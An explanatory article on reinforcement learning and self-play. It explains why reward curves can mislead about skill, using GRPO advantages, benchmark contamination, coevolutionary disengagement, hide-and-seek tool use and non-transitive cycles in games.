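# Learning signals and measures of progress in self-play and reinforcement learning

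## Learning signals and measurements

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule gives the outcome a number called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the program so that high-reward behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers have used this method to train programs to play Go, poker and video games, and more recently to train language models to solve mathematics and programming problems.

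Engineers also plot the reward against training time to see how the run is going. A rising line sometimes reflects growing skill, but changing a learner and finding out how good it is require different things of a number, so it helps to have a term for each use. A learning signal is a number that an algorithm uses to change the learner. A performance measure is a number that people use to find out how good the learner is at the task that matters. A reward is a learning signal by definition, but whether it is also a performance measure depends on how the training works.

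### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) describes the standard loop. The learner observes the state of its environment, such as the position on a board, and picks an action according to a rule called the policy, which usually assigns a probability to each possible action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. An episode is one game or one attempt at a problem, and the return is the total reward collected in it. The algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, and the loop repeats. Engineers occasionally save a copy of the learner, called a checkpoint, so they can compare it with later versions.

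Language models fit the same scheme. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and an action as the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model receives one reward, when the response is complete, so the return is the score of the answer.

In a board game, the environment includes an opponent. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training in which that opponent is a copy of the learner or one of its past versions. With language models, a copy may instead write the problems that the learner has to solve. Much of the theory concerns zero-sum games, where one player's gain equals the other's loss. Two ideas from game theory describe good play in them. A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given,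 fixed opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, the best response is paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with each move equally likely.

A best response works reliably only while the opponent remains predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper beats an opponent who always plays rock, but loses every game if that opponent switches to scissors. A policy's exploitability is how much worse it does than an equilibrium policy when each faces an opponent playing the best response to it. A policy can be highly exploitable even if it wins every game in training.

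### What an update uses

Many of the algorithms in this field descend from the policy gradient. Write $\theta$ for the adjustable numbers inside the model, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $R(x,y)$ for the reward. The direction in which to move $\theta$ to raise the expected reward $J$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

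The last factor is the direction that makes answer $y$ more likely. The bracket in front sets the size and sign of the step in that direction. The baseline $b$ is the number the reward $R$ is compared with, and the difference $R - b$ estimates the advantage, which is how much better an answer did than whatever it is compared with.

Any constant will do for $b$, including zero. The part of the formula that contains $b$ is

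$$b\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The first step holds because a probability times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability. The second holds because the probabilities add up to 1 for every $\theta$, and the gradient of a constant is zero. So shifting every reward by the same constant leaves the expected update unchanged.

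For example, suppose a model has only two possible answers, A and B, and a single number $\theta$ controls the probability $p$ of answer A through the logistic curve. The expected update to $\theta$ is then $p(1-p)(R_A - R_B)$, which depends on the rewards only through their difference. When $p$ is one half, rewards of 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B give an expected update of 0.05, and so do rewards of 0.9 and 0.7.

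A baseline helps because training uses samples, which are noisy. With rewards of 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B and no baseline, drawing A moves $\theta$ by +0.45 and drawing B moves it by −0.35. The average is right, but each step is mostly noise. With a baseline of 0.8, both draws move $\theta$ by +0.05.

In large systems, one program generates the answers and another computes the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Engineers correct for the mismatch by weighting each answer by the ratio of the two probabilities, and they cap extreme ratios so that a few answers do not dominate. Han and Hu show that once the ratios are capped, adding a constant to every reward can change the expected update, contrary to the usual rule. Subtracting the average reward of a group of answers removes the problem because the constant cancels.

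That group average is the baseline in a method now common for language models, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An earlier method, PPO, estimated its baseline with a second network about as large as the model in training. GRPO does without that network. It samples several answers to the same question, scores them all, and gives answer $i$ the advantage

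$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group and std is their standard deviation. Take a group of two, once early in training and once late:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.9 |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Advantages | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |

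The average reward has quadrupled, but the advantages are the same. (This uses the standard deviation as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it, dividing by the number of answers. Dividing by one less gives about −0.71 and +0.71, again in both columns.) The update depends on differences between the answers' rewards, and their overall level cancels out. In a group of two, even the size of the difference has no effect, since rewards of 0.1 and 0.9 would also give −1 and +1. A variant called Dr. GRPO keeps the size by not dividing by the standard deviation, so its advantages are −0.1 and +0.1 both early and late.

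Comparing each answer only with other answers to the same question helps training because it removes the effects of question difficulty and grader strictness. However, the reward plot can still mislead readers. If the grader became 0.6 points more generous between the two columns and the model's answers did not improve, the advantages would be identical, but the plot would show reward rising by 0.6 points.

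### What a measurement needs

Checking whether a model is better in March than it was in January requires a measure of its performance level that means the same thing in both months. A number can provide this if it uses a fixed standard, is independent of training and selection, covers the task that matters, and has a known error.

A score depends on how behaviour is measured, including the questions, the grader, the opponents and the time limit. These conditions can change during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the maximum answer length for DeepSeek-R1-Zero doubled from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. Performance jumped at that step, and DeepSeek-AI attributes the jump to the new limit. A reader who saw only the performance curve might attribute it to the learning algorithm instead. In games, the score depends on the opponents. An Elo rating predicts results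 from the difference between two players' scores, and it can shift when the pool of players changes.

A test is independent of training if the learner has not practised on it. This is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet. DeepSeek-AI searched its training text for any run of ten tokens that also occurred in a test question or solution, and removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. It acknowledges that this filter cannot catch paraphrases.

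Choosing a checkpoint by its test score inflates that score, and this mistake is easier to overlook than training on the test. Suppose twenty checkpoints are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on a 30-question test. Their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, and the best of the twenty will score around 67% on average. An engineer who keeps that checkpoint and reports its score will overstate its skill by about 17 points, even if it never trained on a test question. The solution is to report the score on a held-out test, which nobody has used to train the learner or to choose between versions of it.

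A test has good coverage if it samples the task people care about. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) and the review it draws on, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), treat coverage as part of construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests. The review examined 445 language-model benchmarks. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, 27% of them relied at least partly on convenience sampling, meaning they used questions that were easy to get. Such a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss most of the task.

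*EvalSafetyGap* reports that only 16% of the 445 benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Many of the differences in the other papers may be real, but readers have no good way to tell which. Sampling more answers to each question reduces one source of noise, but it doesn't make up for having too few questions. DeepSeek-AI draws 64 answers from its model for each question of AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and reports the average share correct. On MATH, a collection of problems graded by difficulty, the same model sometimes scored slightly lower on the easiest level than on harder ones. The easiest level had only 43 questions, so each was worth more than two percentage points, and the whole shortfall was one or two unsolved problems.

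### Four combinations

Reward can rise or not, and skill can rise or not. All four combinations occur.

Reward and measured performance both rise when the learner is rewarded for what people want and gets better at it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero received reward for correct final answers, which a program checked against known solutions, and for putting its answer in the required format. During training, its average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

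Reward can also rise while skill falls. DeepSeek-AI scored responses to general requests, which no program can check, using a second network trained to predict which of two responses a judge would prefer. That network's score is a proxy reward, a substitute for a goal that is harder to measure. In one run, the proxy reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. For the released model, the company used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning.

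In self-play, average reward can stay flat while skill rises. Let $u(i,j)$ be the average payoff to policy $i$ against policy $j$. In the symmetric zero-sum games that Zhang and colleagues describe, $u(i,j) = -u(j,i)$. When a policy plays itself, this becomes $u(i,i) = -u(i,i)$, so its average payoff is zero. For example, a chess program that scores +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and alternates colours against an exact copy of itself, averages zero whether it is a beginner or plays better than any human.

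A flat reward can also mean that the model isn't learning. If a model gets sixteen attempts at a problem far beyond it and fails every time, all sixteen rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) points out that this weakens GRPO on tasks that are too hard or too easy. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the standard deviation of a group with $k$ correct answers out of $G$ is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* proves that this quantity is the size of the training update before GRPO divides by it. With sixteen attempts, it is 0.5 when eight succeed, about 0.24 when one does, and zero when none or all do, so the strength of the learning signal isn't a guide to skill either.

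Judging whether training is working therefore takes a second measurement besides the reward curve. The curve can rise in a run that works, like the mathematics run, or in one that damages the model, like the preference run. It can also be flat when a language model is stuck or when a chess program is on its way to surpassing the world champion.

### When one number is enough

Sometimes the reward does serve both purposes. This requires a fixed task, a reward that is the real goal, and fresh test cases.

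*RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (2026) considers a controller that learns when to raise and lower the dosing in a plant while running it. The operator bears the consequences of everything the controller does while learning, including its mistakes and experiments, so the return during learning is the right thing to report. If the operator instead planned to train the controller and then freeze it, the right thing to report would be the frozen policy's performance. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that the curves for these two situations can look alike even though they measure different things.

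For language models, the condition whose failure is easiest to miss is that the training questions must be new to the model. On the first pass through a set of questions, the model answers each one before any update has used it, so the share of correct answers is a fair measure of its ability on questions of that kind. On the second pass, the share partly reflects memory. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, about 1.6 passes through its questions, so its second pass began near step 6,500, but nothing in the reward itself marks this change.

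Self-play against the current copy fails on the fixed task. The opponent is part of the task, and every update replaces the opponent.

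## Rewards earned against an opponent that is also learning

A learner that plays an exact copy of itself earns an average reward of zero, which corresponds to a win rate of 50% if a draw counts as half a win. In practice, the opponent is often a slightly older checkpoint, so the win rate is a little above 50%, and the excess reflects how much the learner has improved since that checkpoint.

The excess over 50% can be tiny even in a very successful run. Suppose each checkpoint wins 51% of its games against the one before. If these advantages add up as Elo ratings assume, the learner beats its original self in about 98% of games after a hundred checkpoints. The training curve stays at 51% throughout, compared with 50% in a run where learning has stopped. Even with 10,000 games behind each point on the plot, the standard error is half a percentage point, so an engineer could easily mistake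 one run for the other.

When two populations compete, each one's adaptations reduce the advantage the other has gained. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Much of the early work on the problem in computing comes from coevolution, in which two populations of programs evolve by competing with each other. A program's fitness, which is its score in these contests, determines how many copies it leaves in the next generation, so fitness plays the same role as reward in reinforcement learning.

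### The numbers game

In most games nobody knows exactly how good a player is, which makes it hard to measure how far score and skill have diverged. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) avoids this problem by using games so simple that each player's skill is a known number. In the simplest, each player is an integer from 0 to 100 and the higher integer wins. Two populations of integers evolve side by side. The algorithm scores each integer by how many opponents it exceeds in a sample from the other population, copies the high scorers, and makes small random changes to the copies.

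Suppose each population has three members, and every member plays all three members of the other population. A win is worth 1 point and a draw half a point.

| Members of each population | Average score of each member | Population average |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 10, 11 | 0.17, 0.50, 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 89, 90, 91 | 0.17, 0.50, 0.83 | 0.50 |

Adding 80 to every integer does not change any score. The score is a good learning signal in both rows, because the highest integer gets the highest score and is copied most. But a researcher who saw only the scores could not tell which row came later.

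The real algorithm can make that climb. Noble's lecture slides, *Co-evolutionary Design II*, describe a version with 25 integers in each population and 15 opponents for each assessment, in which both populations reached the maximum.

The literature has a pair of terms for the two quantities. Richter (2018), in *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates*, defines objective fitness as a value that depends on the individual alone, which in this game is the integer itself. Subjective fitness depends on whom the individual happened to meet:

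$$f_{\text{sub}}(x) = \frac{1}{\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{\mu} \text{score}(x, s_i)$$

Here $s_1,\dots,s_\mu$ are the sampled opponents, and the score is 1 if $x$ has higher objective fitness than $s_i$ and 0 otherwise. Draws score 0, so two populations of all 90s would both average 0. The level of the flat line depends on how the rules treat draws and does not indicate the size of the integers.

Subjective fitness can match objective fitness if the sample of opponents is large and covers the whole range of skill evenly. Against a panel with one opponent at every integer from 0 to 100, a player at 10 wins about 10% of its contests and a player at 90 wins about 89%. In coevolution, the opponents improve with the player and cluster around its level, so they don't cover the range evenly.

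Real games have no such integer. Richter (2018), in *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games*, treats a rating, or the average score over all possible opponents, as an approximation to objective fitness. In one of his examples, five players each play one another once and get a point for each win. There are ten games, so the players average two points each, whether they are beginners or masters. Even a player who wins all four of their games may just have faced weak opponents.

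### Poor play that also scores 50%

Players that have settled into bad habits can also score one half. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, calls this mediocre stability and gives the example of two populations of chess programs that take turns playing White. If every program deliberately loses whenever it plays Black, each wins half its games, as it might if all were trying hard. This arrangement might not last, because a program that started trying to win as Black would score above one half and leave more copies.

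Cartlidge's other example is more convincing. One population generates coin tosses and the other predicts them. The best predictor guesses heads and tails at random, since no generator can then exploit it. But the predictors can also split into a group that always guesses heads and a group that always guesses tails. Against fair coins, every predictor is right half the time, so selection does not favor any other predictor over these. Yet each of them would lose every toss to a generator that always produced the opposite side.

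### When one side wins everything

The numbers game also shows how the learning signal can disappear, a failure called disengagement. If one population holds 9, 10 and 11 while the other has reached 20, 21 and 22, everyone in the weaker population scores 0 and everyone in the stronger one scores 1. The scores no longer distinguish 11 from 9, or 22 from 20. A language model that fails all sixteen attempts at a problem also has no learning signal because its scores are identical, but in disengagement the winners lose their signal as well.

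Cartlidge made this happen on purpose. Each individual was a string of 100 bits representing an integer equal to its number of ones. Both populations had 25 individuals and started with all zeros. A randomly changed bit was equally likely to become a one or a zero in the ordinary population, while in the favoured population it became a one with a probability of 75% in some runs and 90% in others. Without selection, individuals would drift to about 50 ones in the ordinary population and about 75 or 90 in the favoured one. Each individual played five randomly chosen opponents.

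In a typical run with the 75% bias, the populations disengaged between generations 150 and 175, and again between 250 and 500. Each time, both drifted back to the levels that random change alone would produce. The favoured population therefore had a near-perfect score while its members were getting worse. Progress resumed only when the populations came back within range of each other by chance. With the 90% bias, they disengaged within 50 generations and stayed apart.

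Disengagement is less likely when populations are larger and each individual faces more opponents, because the individual is more likely to meet an opponent it can beat or lose to. In Noble's slides, disengagement occurs periodically when each integer faces just one opponent. Cartlidge found that larger samples reduce the risk but do not eliminate it.

His remedy was to stop rewarding total victory in the favoured population. He divided each member's score by that of the population's best member, called the result $x$, and set fitness to

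$$f(x) = \frac{2x}{\lambda} - \frac{x^2}{\lambda^2}$$

This peaks at $x = \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.75$, a member with three quarters of the top score has a fitness of 1, while the top scorer has about 0.89. Members that sometimes lose leave more copies, and the algorithm can use their losses to distinguish better opponents from worse ones. In the typical runs that Cartlidge shows, using this rule from the start kept the two populations engaged throughout, and both reached higher integers than they did without it. Introducing it after the populations had disengaged in the 90% run had no effect, because all the favoured members had the same score by then and the formula gives equal scores equal fitness.

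So a reward less closely matched to the aim of winning produced better players. However, Cartlidge also found that weakening the pressure to win tends to leave both populations engaged but stuck below the best integers.

### Pursuers and evaders

In many contests the two sides have different roles, so symmetry doesn't keep either side's score at one half. The score curves can then rise and fall, which makes them look more informative than they are.

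*Tracking the Red Queen* (Cliff and Miller, 1995) studied simulated pursuers and evaders that evolved against each other. Each individual was tested against the best member of the opposing population's previous generation, so the standard changed as that population did. Cartlidge, citing this work, notes that evasion is often much easier than pursuit at first. Early evaders can therefore score highly against pursuers that can hardly chase. Once the pursuers improve, the evaders' scores may fall even as they get better at escaping.

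To compare generations more fairly, Cliff and Miller also played the best individuals of one generation against the best opponents of others. Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, explain why this comparison can reveal what the fitness curve hides. The contest results can be arranged in a table, with one population's generations as rows and the other's as columns. The usual fitness curve follows the diagonal, where both players change at every step. Two results are comparable only if they share a row or a column, because then one of the players stays the same.

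### Hide-and-seek

The best-known example in reinforcement learning is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Teams of one to three hiders trained against teams of one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each episode, and no agent received a reward during that time. After that, the hiders received +1 at each time step when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The only other reward was a penalty for leaving the arena, so nothing directly encouraged the agents to touch the boxes or ramps.

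They learned to use both, in six stages:

| Stage | New behaviour | Approximate episodes of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers climb into the shelters using ramps | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | 380 million |
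| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building | After stage 5 |

The researchers had expected stage 4 to be the last. Agents can ride a box because the simulator lets them push themselves along even when they are not touching the ground.

Because one team's reward is the negative of the other's, the reward curve shows which team is ahead, but both teams can improve a great deal without moving it. Baker and colleagues note that a team can learn a new skill without any change in its reward. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence in stage 6. According to the researchers, this was probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

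Baker and colleagues identified the stages by watching games and by measuring how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. The number of boxes locked early in the game rose as the hiders learned to stop seekers from riding on them. These measurements were more informative than reward, but they only cover behaviour that someone has thought to measure. They can also be ambiguous, since a box can move the same distance but end up in different places. The researchers expected both methods to become impractical in larger environments, so they proposed testing the agents on other tasks.

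They wrote five such tests, using the same kinds of objects and, in most cases, the same actions:

- **Object Counting:** predict how many boxes have gone left and right after they disappear behind a wall.
- **Lock and Return:** find and lock a box, then go back to the starting point.
- **Sequential Lock:** lock four boxes in an order that the agent has to discover.
- **Construction From Blueprint:** put boxes on marked sites.
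- **Shelter Construction:** build a shelter around a cylinder.

They gave the trained networks a new final layer and trained them further on each task, except in Object Counting, where they trained only the new layer. For comparison, they did the same with randomly initialized networks and with networks trained earlier with a reward for reaching rarely visited states.

The hide-and-seek networks did slightly better than both alternatives on Lock and Return, Sequential Lock and Construction From Blueprint. On Object Counting they did slightly worse than the networks trained to explore. On Shelter Construction they reached the same final reward as networks that started from random values, but learned a little more slowly. The differences are small, and each condition had three training runs, or six for Construction From Blueprint.

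The shelter result is odd, since the hiders had spent hundreds of millions of episodes building shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned the skill in a form too entangled with the original game to reuse easily. A poor result on a transfer test is weak evidence that a skill is missing, because the hiders could clearly build shelters when seekers were after them.

Agents from the six stages also had mixed results when tested. Performance on Lock and Return rose at every stage, and agents from stage 6 did 20% better than those from stage 1. On Object Counting, stage 1 agents did much better than the rest, and later agents lost the ability. On the two construction tasks, performance was mostly unrelated to stage, and agents that had never used a tool did about as well as the others. So the agents improved at hide-and-seek and probably at remembering where they had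 been, but these tests do not show a general improvement in handling objects.

### Choosing what to plot

*ELO Rating System*, a page in the games company Unity's documentation, cautions that total reward may not be a meaningful measure of learning in adversarial games, because it depends entirely on the opponent's skill. It recommends using an Elo rating instead. For Go, *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) uses a curve that takes less computation, adding up the latest network's results against stored earlier networks.

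Another option is to test the learner at regular intervals against a few fixed opponents that are kept out of training. Balla, Long and colleagues (2024) did this for a collection of tabletop games in *PyTAG*. Their learners trained against their own last ten checkpoints, with the newest chosen half the time. Every 20,000 steps, each learner played five games against each of three programs: one that moved at random, one that looked a single move ahead, and one that used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations before choosing a move.

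In most games, the self-play win rate stayed close to 50%, and matches against fixed opponents showed that it was a poor measure of progress. In the two-player version of the card game Exploding Kittens, the self-play win rate was flat and the learner showed no visible improvement during training. The final learner won 51% of its games against random play, 49% against the one-move program and 31% against tree search. In the strategy game Stratego, the self-play win rate swung widely, but the learner quickly found a way to beat all three programs and finished with win rates of 91%, 95% and 88%.

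In Tic Tac Toe, a learner's win rate can fall because its play is improving. Two competent players always draw, so the self-play win rate dropped to nearly zero. The learner's win rate against tree search also fell. About midway through training, it won around 20% of these games with a risky strategy and lost most of the rest. By the end, it won about 5% and drew about 90%. If a draw counts as half a win, its score rose from a little over 20% to about 50%.

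The reward in these Tic Tac Toe games behaved differently because of how draws were scored. The winner received +1 and the loser −1, but each player received +0.5 for a draw, so the game was not zero-sum. The average reward between equal players was half the share of games they drew, and it would have climbed from near zero towards 0.5 as draws became more common. This curve happens to track skill because good Tic Tac Toe ends in draws, but two players who had only learned to avoid winning would produce the same curve.

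Fixed opponents have to be of suitable strength. In Dots and Boxes, a learner trained on the game score beat the random player every time and lost every game to the other two programs, so its win rates could not show small improvements. The margin of victory or defeat can help in such cases. In the card game Sushi Go!, the learner almost never beat tree search, but it lost by fewer points as training went on.

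### Language models that play games

*SPIRAL* (2025) applies self-play to language models to improve their general reasoning. The model plays multi-turn zero-sum games against versions of itself, in environments from a collection called TextArena. The reward is an indirect measure of general reasoning because it depends on an opponent that keeps changing and measures only play in a game. Even a rising win rate against a fixed opponent would show only that the model had become better at the game. *SPIRAL* therefore supports its main claim with performance on mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks.

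This is the same approach as the hide-and-seek transfer tests, but the results are easier to interpret. Baker and colleagues had to retrain part of each network before it could attempt a new task, so their results mixed what the agent already knew with how quickly it could learn. A language model can attempt a mathematics problem after a session of poker without further training, so its scores from before and after the session can be compared directly.

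*GameSmith* (2026) scales up zero-sum self-play with synthesised games. More games give the model more varied practice, but they do not make the self-play reward a better measure of progress, because a model playing a copy of itself still averages a reward of one half in each new symmetric game.

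## Cycles in which every new player beats the last

A long run of narrow wins over previous checkpoints can add up to a large gain in skill, but in some games even large advantages don't accumulate.

Suppose a learner starts by always playing rock. The best response is to always play paper, the best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock. If each new player is the best response to the last, the results look like this:

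| Step | Player | Against the previous player | Against the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper | Wins every game | Wins every game |
| 2 | Scissors | Wins every game | Loses every game |
| 3 | Rock | Wins every game | Draws every game |

A game is non-transitive if player A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. A learner that cycled from C to B to A and back to C would have a 100% win rate against the previous player for as long as training went on, but every third step would return it to where it began.

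Learners that change gradually can go through the same cycle more slowly. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, evolved two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players against each other. Each player was a set of three whole numbers adding up to 100, its percentage chances of choosing each move. Neither population settled on the nearly unbeatable player (33, 33, 34), although it was easy to reach. Whenever one population played more paper, the other gained by playing more scissors, and the first then gained by switching to rock. In one typical run, the best player in one population always played paper in generation 120, moved to rock and then scissors, and was back at paper by about generation 165.

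### Separating skill from cycles

Most games reward skill and also contain some cycles. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, show how to separate the two. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the average payoff to player $v$ against player $w$, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game can take the form

$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w) + c(v,w)$$

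Here $f$ is a skill rating and $c$ is a cyclic part that averages zero for every player across all opponents, so a player's gains in $c$ against some opponents are offset by losses against others.

For a small group of players with equal weight, the calculation is easy. A player's $f$ is its average payoff against the whole group, counting zero against itself, and $c$ is whatever the ratings leave unexplained. Take three successive checkpoints, A, B and C:

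| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average ($f$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.7 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| B | +0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | +0.7 | 0 | +0.2 |

Each checkpoint beats the previous one by 0.7, which means it wins 85% of games. Only 0.2 of that margin is skill, and the other 0.5 is cyclic. When A, the oldest checkpoint, plays C, the newest, A would lose by 0.4 on ratings alone, but the cyclic part adds 0.5 in its favor, so A wins by 0.1. An engineer who compared each checkpoint only with its predecessor would see two large, equal improvements and could not tell how much of them was skill.

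The result of the split depends on which players are in the group. With only rock and paper, paper looks more skilful and the cyclic part is zero. The cycle appears when scissors joins. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a player who seems simply worse than another may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed.

The scale used for payoffs also affects the cyclic part. If A beats B in 90% of games and B beats C in 90%, the Elo formula gives A a win rate of about 99% against C. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, the average payoffs are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.98. For ratings alone to explain them, the third would have to be the sum of the first two, 1.6, but the maximum payoff is 1. The calculation therefore produces a cyclic part even though the stronger player always has the advantage. Using the logarithm of the odds instead of the average payoff removes this artefact, because Elo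 differences add up exactly on that scale.

In a game with no cyclic part, the choice of opponent does not affect which policy is best. It can still affect how fast a learner improves, and self-play helps by supplying opponents of about the right strength. However, Balduzzi and colleagues explain that self-play relies on the assumption that a learner that beats its current copy also beats all earlier copies.

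### Scoring a population instead of a player

In a purely cyclic game every player has the same average score, so ranking individuals is pointless. Balduzzi and colleagues propose comparing whole populations. Imagine two teams, each with its own set of players. Before every game, each team picks one of its players at random, using probabilities that form a Nash equilibrium between the teams. Relative population performance is the first team's average payoff:

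$$v(P,Q) = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,p_i\,q_j$$

$A_{ij}$ is the payoff to player $i$ of team $P$ against player $j$ of team $Q$, and $p_i$ and $q_j$ are the probabilities of picking them. Suppose the first team has rock and paper, and the second has all three moves:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The first team does best by picking rock a third of the time and paper two thirds. The second team picks paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third. The first team's average payoff is then −1/3. With only rock it would always lose and score −1, and with all three moves it would score 0. So a learner that keeps its old checkpoints improves from −1 to −1/3 to 0 over its first two updates, while one that keeps only its newest checkpoint stays at −1.

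Adding a player never lowers a population's score, because the population doesn't have to use that player. In games where players can be ranked by strength, as with Elo ratings, the score compares only the best player on each side.

Balduzzi and colleagues used the measure to compare training algorithms on Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide 10 coins among three areas and the player with more coins in an area wins it. The final agent from self-play did worse than the populations from three other algorithms. But when the researchers kept every agent that self-play had produced, that population slightly outperformed two of the three. So in Blotto, much of self-play's apparent weakness came from discarding earlier agents. In a second allocation game, keeping them narrowed the gap, but self-play still came last.

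Relative population performance measures how well a team holds up against a well-prepared rival, but not how well it exploits weak opponents. A second trio might play rock, paper and scissors less consistently, so that its wins are less certain. Each trio can guarantee a draw by mixing its members equally, so their relative performance is zero. Yet the more consistent trio would win more often against an opponent that always plays rock.

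### Local, historical and global progress

People who train a single player still want to know whether it is getting better. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, argues that much of the confusion about this comes from using one word for three things. In each case, the comparison is between a new player and its ancestors, and both face the same opponents:

| Kind of progress | Opponents used in the comparison |
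|---|---|
| Local | Current opponents |
| Historical | All opponents met so far |
| Global | All possible opponents |

In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that switches from rock to paper makes local progress if its current opponent plays rock. The switch brings no global progress, because rock and paper have the same average score against all three moves.

A new player can beat its ancestor without being the better player. Miconi imagines a player A that beats everyone except Z, and a player Z that loses to everyone except A. Z wins their match, but few people would call Z the better player. Comparing average scores against a common set of opponents avoids this problem. A stricter rule would call one player better only if it did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one, but this leaves many pairs unranked. Miconi cites experiments by Ficici and Pollack in which,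 for over 75% of the players explored, no other player was better in this sense.

Competition rewards local progress directly. Engineers can reward historical progress by also training against an archive of old opponents. They can't reward global progress directly, because that would require opponents that nobody has found yet, but they can estimate it. The usual methods for doing so differ in where the opponents come from.

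### Playing against ancestors

Cliff and Miller displayed their matches between generations of pursuers and evaders in a "Current Individual versus Ancestral Opponent" (CIAO) plot. This triangular grid pairs the best individual of each generation with current and earlier opponents, and each cell's shade shows who won and by how much.

If players improve steadily, they do better against older opponents the older those opponents are, so the shading changes smoothly away from the diagonal, where players face their contemporaries. Regular cycling produces diagonal bands. In the rock-paper-scissors sequence above, each player beats the one from one step back, loses to the one from two steps back and draws with the one from three steps back, and then the pattern repeats.

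Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 published plots. Eight showed smooth progress, four were nearly uniform, and ten had an irregular patchwork of rectangles that they call tartan. None had regular bands. A rectangle forms when the best players on both sides keep the same strategies for several generations, because all their matches then have the same result.

Some researchers had interpreted tartan plots as evidence of cycling. To test this interpretation, Cartlidge and Bullock replaced the three-number players with small programs that chose each move according to the opponent's previous ones. A single mutation could now leave a player's behaviour unchanged or alter it completely. The plot was tartan, and by recording which moves the best players favoured, they found that the populations were cycling, though at irregular intervals. Whenever one population's best player switched to rock, the other's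 switched to paper.

They then ran the same programs with selection switched off, so every player was equally likely to reproduce, whatever its score. With nothing to drive a cycle, the moves followed no consistent order, and the plot was tartan again.

A tartan plot is therefore reasonable evidence against steady progress, but it cannot distinguish a cycle from random drift. The difference matters because a cycling learner is responding to its opponents and may benefit from seeing a wider range of them, whereas a drifting learner may have no useful learning signal. Cartlidge and Bullock recommend examining the strategies themselves, which is easy with three moves but much harder with a neural network.

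### All generations against all

The master tournament, which Nolfi and Floreano introduced in 1998, also includes matches against opponents from later generations. The results form a square grid. If progress is perfect, every champion beats all earlier opponents and loses to all later ones, so the diagonal divides the grid into two solid triangles, one of wins and one of losses. Reversals within a row or column show that abilities were lost.

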